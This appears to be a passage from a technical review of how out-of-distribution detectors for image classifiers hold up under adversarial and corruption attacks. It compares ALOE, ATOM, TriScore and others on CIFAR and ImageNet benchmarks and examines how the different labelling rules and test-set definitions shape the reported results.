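Chen and colleagues define Ω(x) as a set of changes that preserve the meaning of x, so an altered image keeps the original's true label and its status as ID or OOD. A stop sign with slightly changed pixels is still a stop sign, and the detector should accept it even if the classifier calls it a speed-limit sign. This rule follows from the definition, so the only open question is whether a particular perturbation budget preserves meaning, and it is hard to dispute that a budget of 1/255 does.

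Lee and colleagues presented the Mahalanobis detector as a way to catch both OOD inputs and attacks on the classifier, so under their approach a good detector flags the altered sign. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) are less consistent in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They quote the membership rule from Chen and colleagues and describe attacked images as altered versions of ID data, but they score detectors by how well they separate these images from clean ID images, as if the attacked ones were OOD.

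Suppose a classifier attack makes a network classify a stop sign as "speed limit 70". The detector can either flag the image as out-of-distribution or accept it as in-distribution. Each response is correct under one of the two labelling rules and wrong under the other.

| Detector's output | If membership decides | If attacks should be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the sign as ID | Correct | Missed attack |
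| Flags the sign as OOD | False alarm | Correct |

If attacked inputs should be flagged because the system should not act on a wrong label, then ordinary mistakes should be flagged too. The ResNet-50 that Lorenz and colleagues tested mislabels about 24% of clean ImageNet-1K images, yet their evaluation treats clean images as ID. Attacks also do not always produce a wrong label. In their setup, FGSM succeeded on only 59% of CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18. A test for wrong labels should therefore include the clean mistakes and leave out the failed attacks, while a test for tampering should include every altered image, whatever label the classifier gives it.

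Whether flagging helps also depends on what the system does next. Flagging the altered stop sign is useful if the system then alerts the driver, but if it ignores the sign, the car drives on, which is what an inlier attacker wants. The membership rule has the opposite weakness. A detector can be perfect by that rule and still pass on a dangerous label, so the classifier has to be fixed separately.

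The disagreement is partly about whether the detector should test if the picture shows one of the training classes or if the classifier's label is reliable. Both aims are reasonable, but they lead to different answers for the altered stop sign. A paper can avoid the problem by reporting the share of attacked ID images that the detector accepts, without calling it an error rate.

### What detectors do with classifier attacks at 1/255

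Chen and colleagues tested their view by attacking classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255. They measured the share of attacked images that each of nine detectors flagged as OOD, with thresholds set to accept 95% of clean ID images. On CIFAR-10, the share ranged from 4.02% for ODIN to 12.95% for Outlier Exposure combined with ODIN. On CIFAR-100, it ranged from 0.06% for the softmax score to 8.08% for a network trained partly on attacked images. They conclude that such images are closer to ID than to OOD.

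The baseline for these rates is 5%, the share of clean ID images that the same thresholds reject. Most of the detectors flagged attacked CIFAR-10 images somewhat more often than that, so the attack had a detectable effect. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score flagged attacked images almost a hundred times less often than clean ones. It accepted them because the attack had made the classifier unusually confident, not because the classifier had recognised the objects.

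The experiment therefore shows that these detectors mostly follow the membership rule. It can't show that the rule is right, because someone who wants attacks flagged would conclude from the same numbers that all nine detectors failed.

The result is also specific to the small budget. In this test, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 7.13% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. When Lorenz and colleagues ran PGD against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255, their Mahalanobis detector separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 84.48%. The networks and detector versions also differ, but an attack with eight times the budget can make much larger changes to an image, which are easier to detect.

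### Training on altered inliers and outliers

To defend against outlier and inlier attacks, Chen and colleagues developed ALOE, short for Adversarial Learning with inlier and Outlier Exposure. It extends Outlier Exposure by attacking both the ID training images and the outliers during training and fitting the network to the altered versions:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\delta'}\, -\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k \log p_k(u+\delta')\Big]$$

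θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training image with label y, and u is an outlier. Each δ must stay within the budget. For a training image, PGD searches for the change that most reduces the probability of the correct class, and the network learns to give the correct label anyway. For an outlier, PGD searches for the change that makes the output least uniform, and the network learns to keep its output close to uniform. The weight λ is 0.5 in all experiments. The outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures from the web.

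ALOE's first term trains the network against an attack on the classifier, although ALOE is meant to protect the detector. This fits the membership rule well because, if training succeeds, the network accepts the altered stop sign and labels it "stop", so the detector does not need to flag it.

The tests used a budget of 1/255 and altered both the ID and the OOD images. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets. Two partial versions of ALOE show how much each kind of altered image contributes.

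| Training method | FPR95, natural | FPR95, attacked | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 4.47% | 99.99% | 25.13% |
| Altered ID images, no outliers | 66.99% | 98.44% | 66.73% |
| Altered ID images, unaltered outliers | 10.46% | 88.91% | 78.39% |
| ALOE (both altered) | 5.47% | 53.99% | 91.26% |
| ALOE, scored with ODIN | 4.48% | 41.59% | 92.69% |

Altering the outliers during training has the largest effect on the false positive rate. Without this step, the network learns to assign low confidence only to unaltered outliers, and the attack easily raises that confidence again. On natural images, the FPR95 is slightly higher, at 5.47% compared with 4.47% for Outlier Exposure, and Chen and colleagues report almost the same accuracy on clean ID images.

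The paper's headline figure, an AUROC gain of 58.4 points on CIFAR-10, compares ALOE with Outlier Exposure when both are scored with ODIN. Despite this gain, even the best version accepts more than 40% of attacked OOD images at the smallest perturbation budget that an 8-bit image allows.

Results on the other datasets vary widely. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, ALOE's attacked FPR95 was 0.66%. The OOD images were photographs and textures that look nothing like signs, and Outlier Exposure alone reached 25.85%. On CIFAR-100, ALOE accepted 92.01% of attacked OOD images, or 88.50% when scored with ODIN. Its natural FPR95 was already around 60%, so the network separated OOD images poorly even without an attack.

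### Sixteen detectors under classifier attacks

Lorenz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison based on the flagging rule. They tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which use a trained classifier without changing its weights, on four classifier attacks. PGD and FGSM used an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet images. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary to another class. Masked PGD changes only a small square of the image but doesn't limit how much each pixel can change, so people can see the change.

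On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, every attack succeeded on at least 93% of the images. The AUROC here is the probability that a random attacked ID image has a higher OOD score than a random clean one.

| Detector | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 89.98% | 52.93% | 49.18% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23% | 50.99% | 73.33% | 65.11% |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 55.74% | 48.40% | 68.43% | 58.09% |
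| Softmax score | 4.08% | 22.21% | 70.45% | 60.76% |
| Energy | 0.12% | 10.64% | 74.42% | 63.79% |

The Mahalanobis detector is almost perfect against PGD and close to chance against FGSM, even though FGSM is the weaker attack. The energy detector shows the opposite pattern. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 detectors are inadequate and that only the two based on Mahalanobis distance partly succeed.

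An AUROC of 0.12% means that the energy detector gives an attacked image a higher OOD score than a clean one in only about 1 in 800 pairs. The energy score therefore separates attacked images from clean ones almost perfectly, but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC against PGD to 99.88%, but it would also lower the AUROC against FGSM from 74.42% to 25.58% and make the detector accept the natural OOD inputs that it now catches.

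PGD probably reverses the energy score because it keeps raising the classifier's loss after the label has changed. For example, the largest logit of a clean image might be 15, and PGD might drive a wrong class up to 40. If the other logits are much smaller, the energy scores are about −15 and −40, so the attacked image looks far more familiar than the clean one. FGSM's single step often produces a wrong prediction with low confidence, which the energy score can detect. DeepFool tends to leave images near a class boundary, where confidence is also low. On CIFAR-10, the softmax score had an AUROC of 86.85% against DeepFool and 43.62% against PGD.

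The Mahalanobis detector measures distance in feature space rather than the classifier's confidence. An attack can raise that confidence while moving the features in a direction in which the training data hardly vary, and the covariance matrix turns such a move into a large distance. Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier work attributing the detector's resilience to the covariance matrix. This would explain its success against PGD. A single FGSM step may not move the features far enough to be detected.

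The choice of rule determines which detector counts as correct on these images. The energy detector's AUROC of 0.12% means that at most about 0.13% of attacked images score above a threshold that accepts 95% of clean ones, because each such image outscores at least 95% of the clean images. The detector therefore accepts practically every PGD image. By a similar calculation, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of 99.95% means that it accepts at most about 1% of them. Under the flagging rule, the energy detector is wrong almost every time and the Mahalanobis detector is right at least 99% of the time, while the membership rule reverses both results.

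The Mahalanobis detector's success also depends on the attacker not targeting it. It scored 99.95% against an attack on the classifier, which is no evidence that it can withstand an attack on itself. Fort attacked the detector's score directly and reduced its AUROC to 41.33% with a quarter of the budget. The two numbers don't measure the same ability, because Fort used an outlier attack on a different network.

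### Whether attention maps identify an attack

Lorenz and colleagues, who also propose four levels of increasingly demanding evaluation, try to make the definition of an attacked input more precise. They keep the membership rule and add a condition on the classifier's attention map A, which shows the parts of an image that most influenced its decision:

$$A_C(x) \neq A_C(x')$$

Here C is the classifier, x is the clean image and x′ is the attacked one. The maps come from Grad-CAM, which takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each by how strongly it affects the output, and adds them up. The result is a heat map laid over the image. An attack might move the hottest region from a dog's face to the grass beside it.

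To test the condition, they compared the maps of clean and attacked images using two measures. The first adds up the squared pixel differences between the maps. The second, the structural similarity index, compares their overall structure and equals 1 if they are identical. A large difference with low similarity means that the network relies on different parts of the image after the attack.

Many attacked images did show a large change in the map, but an attack can succeed without a visible one. DeepFool changed the label of every image and left many of the maps nearly the same.

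Taken literally, the condition requires only that the two maps differ, which is too broad. Light noise, slight blur or a small change in brightness will normally change the map too, even though nobody has attacked the image. A useful definition would need a threshold for how much the map must change, but DeepFool shows that any threshold high enough to ignore harmless changes may miss real attacks. Lorenz and colleagues compared clean images only with attacked ones, so their results don't show how much harmless changes of the same size alter the maps.

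A deployed detector also could not check the condition, since it receives x′ without the original x. The maps may still help researchers understand what an attack did to a classifier, but they don't settle the dispute over labels, because a changed map is compatible with calling the image either ID or OOD.

### TriScore and its ten attacks

TriScore, the newest of these detectors, also belongs to unified robustness. Gursoy and Mansard tested it against ten attacks, all aimed at the classifier. The attacker uses the correct ImageNet labels to make a fixed network misclassify each image, and never sees TriScore's output. The evaluation treats the attacked ID images as OOD, so flagging one counts as a success, whereas Chen and colleagues would count it as a false alarm.

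The detector combines three signals, on the assumption that an attack that evades one may still be detected by another. The first is an energy score from which TriScore removes each class's average logit. The second estimates how easily the decision would change. It is the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next four, divided by the length of the gap's gradient with respect to late features. If the gap is 4 and the gradient has length 2, a feature change of about 2 would close the gap. If the gradient has length 8, a change of about 0.5 would be enough, so the image gets a higher OOD score.

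The third signal compares the classifier's output for the original image with its outputs for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped copy. TriScore uses clean ID images to put all three signals on a common scale. For each input, it then gives more weight to any signal that is unusually high.

The ten attacks include FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and masked PGD, along with a black-box attack called Square, which uses only the model's outputs. Those with an L∞ budget used 4/255. Averaged over the ten, TriScore had a better AUROC than all 15 other post-hoc detectors on each of four networks:

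| Network | TriScore | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.11% | 60.39% (PRO) |
| RegNet | 72.04% | 71.09% (PRO) |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.11% | 61.99% (GEN) |
| Swin-T | 65.91% | 65.43% (GEN) |

TriScore's lead is consistent but small, and an AUROC of 62% is not far above chance. Much of the benefit seems to come from combining detectors in general. Gursoy and Mansard's combination of three existing detectors (GEN, KNN and the softmax score) averaged 66.8% over the four networks, against 65.8% for TriScore. However, that combination has to store and search the features of the whole training set, which TriScore does not. The 15 competitors don't include a Mahalanobis detector, the only type that did well against PGD in the comparison by Lorenz and colleagues.

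On natural OOD images, TriScore ranks in the middle of the detectors tested, with a mean AUROC of 82.67% compared with 87.12% for the best detector, CADRef. Gursoy and Mansard also tried attacks aimed at TriScore and report that it is not robust to them. They limit their claim to attackers who don't take the detector into account.

Gursoy and Mansard's results for other detectors differ sharply from those of Lorenz and colleagues. Both teams used the OpenOOD framework and ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. For the energy detector, Gursoy and Mansard report an AUROC of 49.37%, while Lorenz and colleagues report 0.12%. For the softmax score, the figures are 57.37% and 4.08%.

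Under FGSM the two papers' results are similar, at 73.49% and 74.42% for energy and 70.85% and 70.45% for softmax, so the networks or detectors are unlikely to explain the gap under PGD. The budget fully specifies an FGSM attack, but PGD also needs a number of steps and a step size. More steps or larger ones could drive the wrong class's logit much higher within the same budget. If that is the cause, "PGD at 4/255" doesn't describe a test set precisely enough to reproduce it, and the missing settings can determine whether a detector looks uninformative or almost perfectly reversed.

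## Four kinds of test set: natural, corrupted, norm-bounded and combined

Fog, blur and a poor camera also alter pictures, often by far more than 8/255 per pixel value, and an attacker can exploit these changes as well as small pixel changes. In the ATOM paper, Chen and colleagues classify OOD test inputs by how each picture may be altered before the detector scores it.

| Kind | Changes allowed to an OOD picture | How the change is selected | What the attacker needs |
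|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | None | No selection | Nothing |
| Corrupted | One of 75 ready-made corruptions, such as fog or blur | The attacker keeps the version with the lowest OOD score | The detector's outputs (black-box) |
| Norm-bounded | Any change of at most 8/255 per pixel value | The attacker runs PGD on the OOD score or a stand-in for it | The model's internals (white-box) |
| Combined | The worst corruption, followed by a norm-bounded change | The attacker does both in turn | The model's internals (white-box) |

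All four kinds of test set start from the same base sets and use the same unaltered ID images, so any difference in a detector's FPR95 comes from the changes to the OOD images.

For natural inputs, the perturbation set Ω(x) in the false positive rate formula should be {0}, meaning no change to the input. Chen and colleagues instead write Ω = ∅, the empty set. The formula would then take the maximum over an empty set, which is undefined. Setting that maximum to zero would give every detector a false positive rate of zero. Their natural results clearly come from unaltered images, so the error affects only the notation.

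### Common corruptions as attacks

The 75 corruptions come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) and were designed to test classifiers. There are 15 types, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, each with five levels of severity.

Hendrycks and Dietterich measure a classifier's average accuracy over the corruptions, and they contrast this with adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst case. Chen and colleagues keep the corruptions but replace the average with the worst case. For a detector with threshold τ and a set C of 75 corruptions, the two error rates are:

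$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c \in C}\Pr_{x \sim Q}\left[s(c(x)) < \tau\right], \qquad \text{worst case} = \Pr_{x \sim Q}\left[\min_{c \in C} s(c(x)) < \tau\right]$$

The average error and the chance of at least one error can differ greatly. Suppose a detector accepts each of 75 corrupted versions of a mailbox picture with probability 2%, independently of the others. Its average error is 2%, but the chance that it accepts at least one version is 1 − 0.98⁷⁵, or about 78%. The gap is usually smaller in practice because errors are not independent. A detector that wrongly accepts a picture in light fog will often accept it in thick fog too.

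We therefore can't infer much from the worst-case rate alone about how often a detector fails in ordinary bad weather. Outlier Exposure, for example, has a corrupted FPR95 of 56.25% on CIFAR-10. Its average error across all 75 versions of each picture could be anywhere from 0.75%, if it accepted only one version of each picture that fooled it, to 56.25%, if it accepted all 75.

Taking the worst version also gives harsh corruptions more influence. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They correct for this by dividing a classifier's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging. The worst-case test has no such correction, so a few harsh corruptions may decide most of the results.

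The attacker needs only the OOD scores of the 75 versions, not access to the network. At a fixed threshold, the detector's "accept" or "reject" decisions are enough to show whether an attack succeeds, because the lowest score is below the threshold exactly when the detector accepts at least one version.

Chen and colleagues call this a more realistic attack because the corruptions could appear naturally. Each one could, but the attack tries 75 conditions and keeps the most misleading one, and that selection doesn't happen naturally. The test fits an attacker who can upload edited pictures, or a system that will encounter the same object in many conditions and must not accept it even once.

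More seriously, the test corrupts only the OOD pictures. A detector that flagged every foggy or blurred picture would get a corrupted FPR95 close to zero, but it would also reject real speed-limit signs in fog, which are still ID. A low corrupted FPR95 is therefore a good result only if the detector also accepts corrupted ID pictures.

### What the combined attack leaves out

For the combined kind, Chen and colleagues cite *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), which combines two kinds of change to fool classifiers. An additive change adjusts each pixel separately by a small amount. A functional change applies one rule to every pixel, such as making the whole picture 10% brighter. People notice uniform changes less easily, so a functional change can be larger.

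Laidlaw and Feizi prove that combining an additive attack with a functional attack can produce pictures that neither can produce alone. For example, a grey picture might have two pixels, both at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The additive attack may change each pixel by up to 0.03, and the functional attack may multiply both by the same number from 0.9 to 1.1. Brightening the picture by 10% gives (0.55, 0.55), and an additive change can then turn this into (0.58, 0.52). The additive attack alone could not produce this picture because the first pixel has moved by 0.08, and the functional attack alone could not because it keeps equal pixels equal.

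Each part of Laidlaw and Feizi's combined attack can leave the input unchanged, so the combined set contains every additive change and every functional change. If the attacker searches perfectly, the combined attack is at least as strong as either part alone.

This guarantee doesn't carry over to ATOM's combined kind. According to the paper's appendix, the attacker first finds the corruption c* that gives the picture its lowest OOD score, and then runs PGD on the corrupted picture:

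$$c^* = \arg\min_{c \in C} s(c(x)), \qquad \Omega_{\text{comb}}(x) = \{\,c^*(x) - x + \delta \;:\; \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The attacker starts from the corrupted picture, and a change of 8/255 can't remove thick fog. The combined set therefore contains the worst corrupted picture (the case δ = 0) but generally not the norm-bounded versions of the original. With a perfect search, FPR95 on the combined set is at least as high as on the corrupted set, but it can be lower than on the norm-bounded set.

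The attack also chooses the corruption before running PGD, so it can miss the best pairing of the two. Suppose fog lowers a picture's OOD score to 0.6 and blur lowers it to 0.7. The attack picks fog because its score is lower. If PGD can then lower the foggy version's score by 0.1 and the blurred version's by 0.4, the attack ends at 0.5 when blur would have given 0.3. Running PGD on all 75 corrupted versions would avoid this, but it would take 3,000 steps per picture instead of 40. It would also come close to including the norm-bounded set, since the mildest corruptions barely change some pictures.

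### How ATOM trains a detector

ATOM stands for Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining. It trains a classifier with K ordinary classes and one extra class for outliers, whose probability serves as the OOD score. The training objective is:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_{K+1}(u+\delta)\Big]$$

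The network learns to give each ID picture x its correct label y and to put each outlier u in the extra class, even when u has been attacked. Chen and colleagues set λ to 1 and attack half the outliers in each batch, using five PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. Unlike ALOE, ATOM doesn't alter the ID pictures.

ATOM also selects which outliers to train on. Without selection, the network soon gives most outliers an OOD score close to 1, and further training on these easy examples improves it little. Before each pass through the CIFAR training data, ATOM draws 400,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images and sorts them by the current network's OOD score. It skips the lowest-scoring fraction, set by a parameter q, and keeps the next 100,000 pictures. For CIFAR-10, q is 0.125, so ATOM skips the 50,000 lowest-scoring pictures.

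It skips the lowest scores because some of those pictures aren't outliers. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of Tiny Images, so Tiny Images contains other pictures of the same classes, and training on them as outliers would teach the network to reject ID inputs. When Chen and colleagues took their outliers from a version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, starting with the lowest scores (q = 0) worked best.

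They also support mining with a proof for a simplified case where the ID data follow a d-dimensional normal distribution. Learning a robust detector from ID data alone takes on the order of d/γ² examples, where γ measures the margin between ID and OOD data and is at least 1. Adding mined outliers reduces this to about d/γ⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof covers only norm-bounded attacks, not corruptions such as fog or blur.

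### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the FPR95 of four methods and two partial versions of ATOM, averaged over six base sets. SOFL trains a second output on outliers with several reject classes, and ACET trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked outliers.

| Method | Natural | Corrupted | Norm-bounded | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 3.66% | 56.25% | 99.94% | 99.99% |
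| SOFL | 2.78% | 62.07% | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| ACET | 12.28% | 66.93% | 74.45% | 96.88% |
| ATOM without mining | 2.65% | 42.28% | 44.31% | 65.17% |
| ATOM without attacks in training | 1.87% | 30.58% | 99.90% | 99.99% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 25.26% | 20.55% | 38.89% |

ATOM has the lowest FPR95 in every column. The two partial versions suggest that its parts contribute differently. Attacking outliers in training is essential on the norm-bounded test set, where FPR95 is 99.90% without it, but it lowers FPR95 on the corrupted set by only about five points. Mining lowers FPR95 by 17 points on the corrupted set and by almost 24 on the norm-bounded set.

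Neither part reduces accuracy much. ATOM classifies 95.20% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 94.79% for Outlier Exposure. Training ATOM takes about 21 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5 hours for Outlier Exposure.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that ATOM resists corruptions although it never trains on corrupted pictures. They did, however, use corrupted pictures to choose q, taking the value with the lowest FPR95 averaged over all four kinds of input on a separate set of validation outliers. On CIFAR-10 this made no difference, because q = 0.125 gave the lowest FPR95 for each kind. On CIFAR-100, q = 0.25 was best for natural and norm-bounded inputs and q = 0.5 for corrupted and combined ones. The average was lowest at 0.5, so the choice of q for CIFAR-100 depended on corrupted pictures.

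Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once. The gap between 99.94% and 20.55% is far too large to be due to chance, but a gap of a few points may not reappear with another random seed.

### The kinds do not form a ladder

For Outlier Exposure, the test sets get harder in the order natural, corrupted, norm-bounded, combined. The order is different for ATOM, which accepts fewer norm-bounded pictures than corrupted ones. The difference is much larger on CIFAR-100, where ATOM's FPR95 is 32.30% on natural inputs, 93.15% on corrupted, 38.72% on norm-bounded and 93.44% on combined. Because the order varies by detector, it doesn't justify running only the combined attack and treating the result as an upper limit.

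The order also changes with details unrelated to how the kinds are defined. The next table compares ATOM's FPR95 on corrupted and norm-bounded inputs under different conditions. The standard set-up uses a DenseNet, outliers from Tiny Images and 40 PGD steps. The longer PGD attack uses 100 steps and five random restarts.

| ID data and set-up | Corrupted | Norm-bounded | Harder kind |
|---|---|---|---|
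| CIFAR-10, standard | 25.26% | 20.55% | Corrupted |
| CIFAR-10, longer PGD | 25.26% | 26.88% | Norm-bounded |
| CIFAR-10, q = 0.25 | 22.71% | 24.93% | Norm-bounded |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 13.17% | 33.66% | Norm-bounded |
| CIFAR-10, outliers from ImageNet | 16.17% | 7.46% | Corrupted |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 93.15% | 38.72% | Corrupted |
| CIFAR-100, longer PGD | 93.15% | 45.11% | Corrupted |
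| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 94.46% | 44.30% | Corrupted |

A longer attack undoes the reversal on CIFAR-10, but the reversal on CIFAR-100 remains under the longer attack and when the network is changed. It also appears on all six base sets.

Whether ACET accepts more corrupted or norm-bounded pictures also depends on the source of its outliers. It accepts 66.93% of corrupted pictures and 74.45% of norm-bounded ones with outliers from Tiny Images, but 53.85% of corrupted pictures and 17.10% of norm-bounded ones with outliers from ImageNet.

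An average over base sets can hide further reversals. These are ATOM's results on five of the six base sets for CIFAR-10:

| Base set | Natural | Corrupted | Norm-bounded | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.25% | 16.38% | 0.38% | 17.27% |
| Places365 scenes | 6.30% | 31.44% | 6.96% | 32.99% |
| Textures | 1.81% | 20.05% | 10.05% | 29.01% |
| iSUN scenes | 0.66% | 15.10% | 52.48% | 51.94% |
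| LSUN scenes, shrunk | 0.41% | 16.77% | 52.76% | 50.33% |

The averages imply that the sixth set, SVHN, is at about 52% on corrupted inputs and under 1% on norm-bounded ones. On norm-bounded inputs, two of the six base sets are above 50% and the other four are at about 10% or below, so ATOM's average of 20.55% describes none of them well.

The two LSUN sets come from the same collection of scenes. Chen and colleagues made one by cutting out patches of 32 by 32 pixels and the other by shrinking whole photographs to that size. ATOM accepts about as many corrupted pictures from one set as from the other, but under the norm-bounded attack it accepts 0.38% of the patches and 52.76% of the shrunken photographs.

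On shrunken LSUN and iSUN, the combined attack is also slightly less effective than the norm-bounded attack alone. Differences this small could be chance, but they are consistent with the definition, because the combined set doesn't contain the norm-bounded one.

Corrupted and norm-bounded inputs have no fixed order of difficulty because they are hard in different ways. A corruption can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, but the attacker has only 75 corruptions to choose from. A norm-bounded attacker makes much smaller changes but can adjust 3,072 values independently, which is very effective against a detector that has never trained on such attacks. ATOM trains on norm-bounded attacks with the same 8/255 limit as the test, but it doesn't train on fog.

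An attacker can be sure of finding the worst of the 75 corrupted versions by scoring them all, but PGD may miss the worst norm-bounded change. The results for the longer PGD attack in the table show that this matters.

One result on CIFAR-100 looks like a more extreme case. With SVHN as the base set, ATOM has an FPR95 of 37.78% and an AUROC of 93.68% on both natural and norm-bounded inputs. PGD's random starting point alone would normally change some scores, so the identical figures may mean that the search made no progress, which would make the detector look more robust than it is.

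The combined result also can't be predicted from the results of its parts. With SVHN as the ID data, ATOM accepts 5.47% of corrupted pictures and 7.02% of norm-bounded ones. If the combined attack succeeded only on pictures that one of the parts could get accepted, its FPR95 would be at most 12.49%, the sum of the two rates, but it is 96.33%. With outliers from ImageNet, the rates are 7.03% for corrupted pictures, 0.14% for norm-bounded ones and only 7.30% for the combined attack. The definitions guarantee only one ordering, that the combined set is at least as hard as the corrupted set, and this holds in all the averages.

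### When FPR95 and AUROC disagree

Which kind looks harder can also depend on the metric. These are the AUROC figures for ATOM and its version without mining on CIFAR-10, beside their FPR95:

| Method and metric | Corrupted | Norm-bounded | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM without mining, FPR95 | 42.28% | 44.31% | 65.17% |
| ATOM without mining, AUROC | 91.94% | 68.64% | 72.62% |
| ATOM, FPR95 | 25.26% | 20.55% | 38.89% |
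| ATOM, AUROC | 95.29% | 88.94% | 86.71% |

Without mining, FPR95 is about 21 points worse on combined attacks than on norm-bounded ones, but AUROC is 4 points better. Similarly, the full version of ATOM does worse on corruptions than on norm-bounded attacks by FPR95 but better by AUROC. On CIFAR-100, ATOM does worse on corruptions by both metrics.

The figures without mining are enough to work out what happens. AUROC is the average share of ID pictures that an OOD picture outscores. An OOD picture that the detector rejects scores above the threshold, so it outscores at least 95% of ID pictures. Under the norm-bounded attack the detector rejects 55.69% of OOD pictures. If a is the average share outscored by the accepted pictures, and r is the same average for the rejected ones, then:

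$$0.5569\,r + 0.4431\,a = 0.6864, \qquad 0.95 \le r \le 1$$

This puts a between about 29% and 36%. The same calculation for the combined attack gives between 58% and 61%. The combined attack gets more pictures accepted, but their scores are closer to the threshold than those from the norm-bounded attack, which fall further into the range of ordinary ID pictures.

At a fixed threshold, the combined attack is worse. AUROC matters more if the operator might change the threshold. To catch an attacked picture that outscores a third of ID pictures, the operator would also have to reject the two-thirds that score higher, compared with only 40% for an attacked picture that outscores 60%.

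AUROC can also differ widely between two detectors that fail about equally often. ROWL, a detector by Sehwag and colleagues, scores every picture either 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, it accepts 99.98% of norm-bounded pictures, about the same as Outlier Exposure's 99.94%. Yet ROWL's AUROC is 49.49%, compared with 0.34% for Outlier Exposure.

The difference comes from ties. ROWL assigns 0 to 98.96% of ID images and to nearly every attacked image, so most comparisons between them are ties. AUROC counts each tie as half, which gives ROWL about 49.5%. Outlier Exposure's scores are continuous, so ties are rare and the attack can push its AUROC close to zero.

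### Later use of the classification

These 2020 and 2021 figures come from small networks and 32-by-32-pixel images, so they don't show how well current detectors perform. The reversals matter more today than the error rates because they show that the test sets had no fixed order of difficulty.

The 2024 survey by Karunanayake and colleagues explains ATOM in detail, but its summary table lists only the norm-bounded result. The survey also criticises one detector for being tested only on noise, blur and snow, because such a test measures average rather than worst-case performance. That is true if the tester averages over the corruptions, but not if an attacker selects the worst one, as in ATOM.

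Four papers from 2025 and 2026 divide the tests in other ways, though they are too few to show whether the field has dropped the older classification. *HALO* (2025) considers norm-bounded attacks and separates attacks on ID images from attacks on outliers. It argues that a detector must train on attacked versions of both kinds of image. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) divides natural inputs into near-OOD and far-OOD sets, then applies two white-box PGD attacks with a range of budgets. Varying the budget gives an ordered series of tests, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

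*RODEO* (2025) groups its results by attack method. With one CIFAR-10 class at a time treated as normal, its average AUROC is 87.4% on clean inputs, 85.6% under a black-box attack, 70.2% under 1,000-step PGD and 69.3% under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks. *Informed Mixing* (2025) uses the 75 corruptions as Hendrycks and Dietterich intended, to measure the average drop in a classifier's accuracy, and tests OOD detection separately on natural images.

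## Attacked inputs that are not small pixel changes

A small perturbation limit suits attacks on ID inputs, because the altered picture must still show the same class. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign, and a classifier that answered "speed limit" would be right. Limiting the change in each pixel value to 8/255 rules this out without anyone having to check the picture.

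An attacker who starts from a mailbox can make much larger changes. The image is still OOD if the attacker paints the mailbox red, turns it on its side or replaces it with a tree, as long as the result doesn't show a traffic sign. Karunanayake and colleagues therefore argue that attackers can change OOD inputs without any norm limit. Adversarial training typically covers only a small region around each outlier, so they expect it to work poorly against such changes.

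Some real attackers make large changes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of explicit images whose uploaders evaded content filters with obvious distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture. An attacker's purpose still limits how much they can change a picture. These uploaders, for example, need it to still show the explicit content.

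Tests with a small budget are still useful for finding failures, since allowing more changes can only raise the false positive rate. But passing such a test is weak evidence that a detector can withstand larger changes.

### Checking that an altered input is still OOD

Removing the limit altogether makes the false positive rate almost useless. Suppose Ω(x) contains every change that leaves the picture outside the training classes. The attacker can then turn any OOD picture into any other, so the starting picture x no longer matters:

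$$\mathrm{FPR} = \max_{x' \in \mathcal{O}} \mathbf{1}\{s(x') < \tau\}$$

Here 𝒪 is the set of all possible OOD pictures. The rate is 100% if the detector accepts even one of them and 0% otherwise, so almost every real detector would score 100%. A useful test has to limit the attacker, but the limit can be based on which pictures are plausible instead of how much the pixels change.

Larger changes also require a check that the attacked input is still OOD, which is unnecessary when the perturbation budget is small. A search for the lowest OOD score may turn the mailbox into a real traffic sign, which the detector should accept. Counting this as an error would inflate the false positive rate, just as in-distribution images do when they contaminate natural OOD sets.

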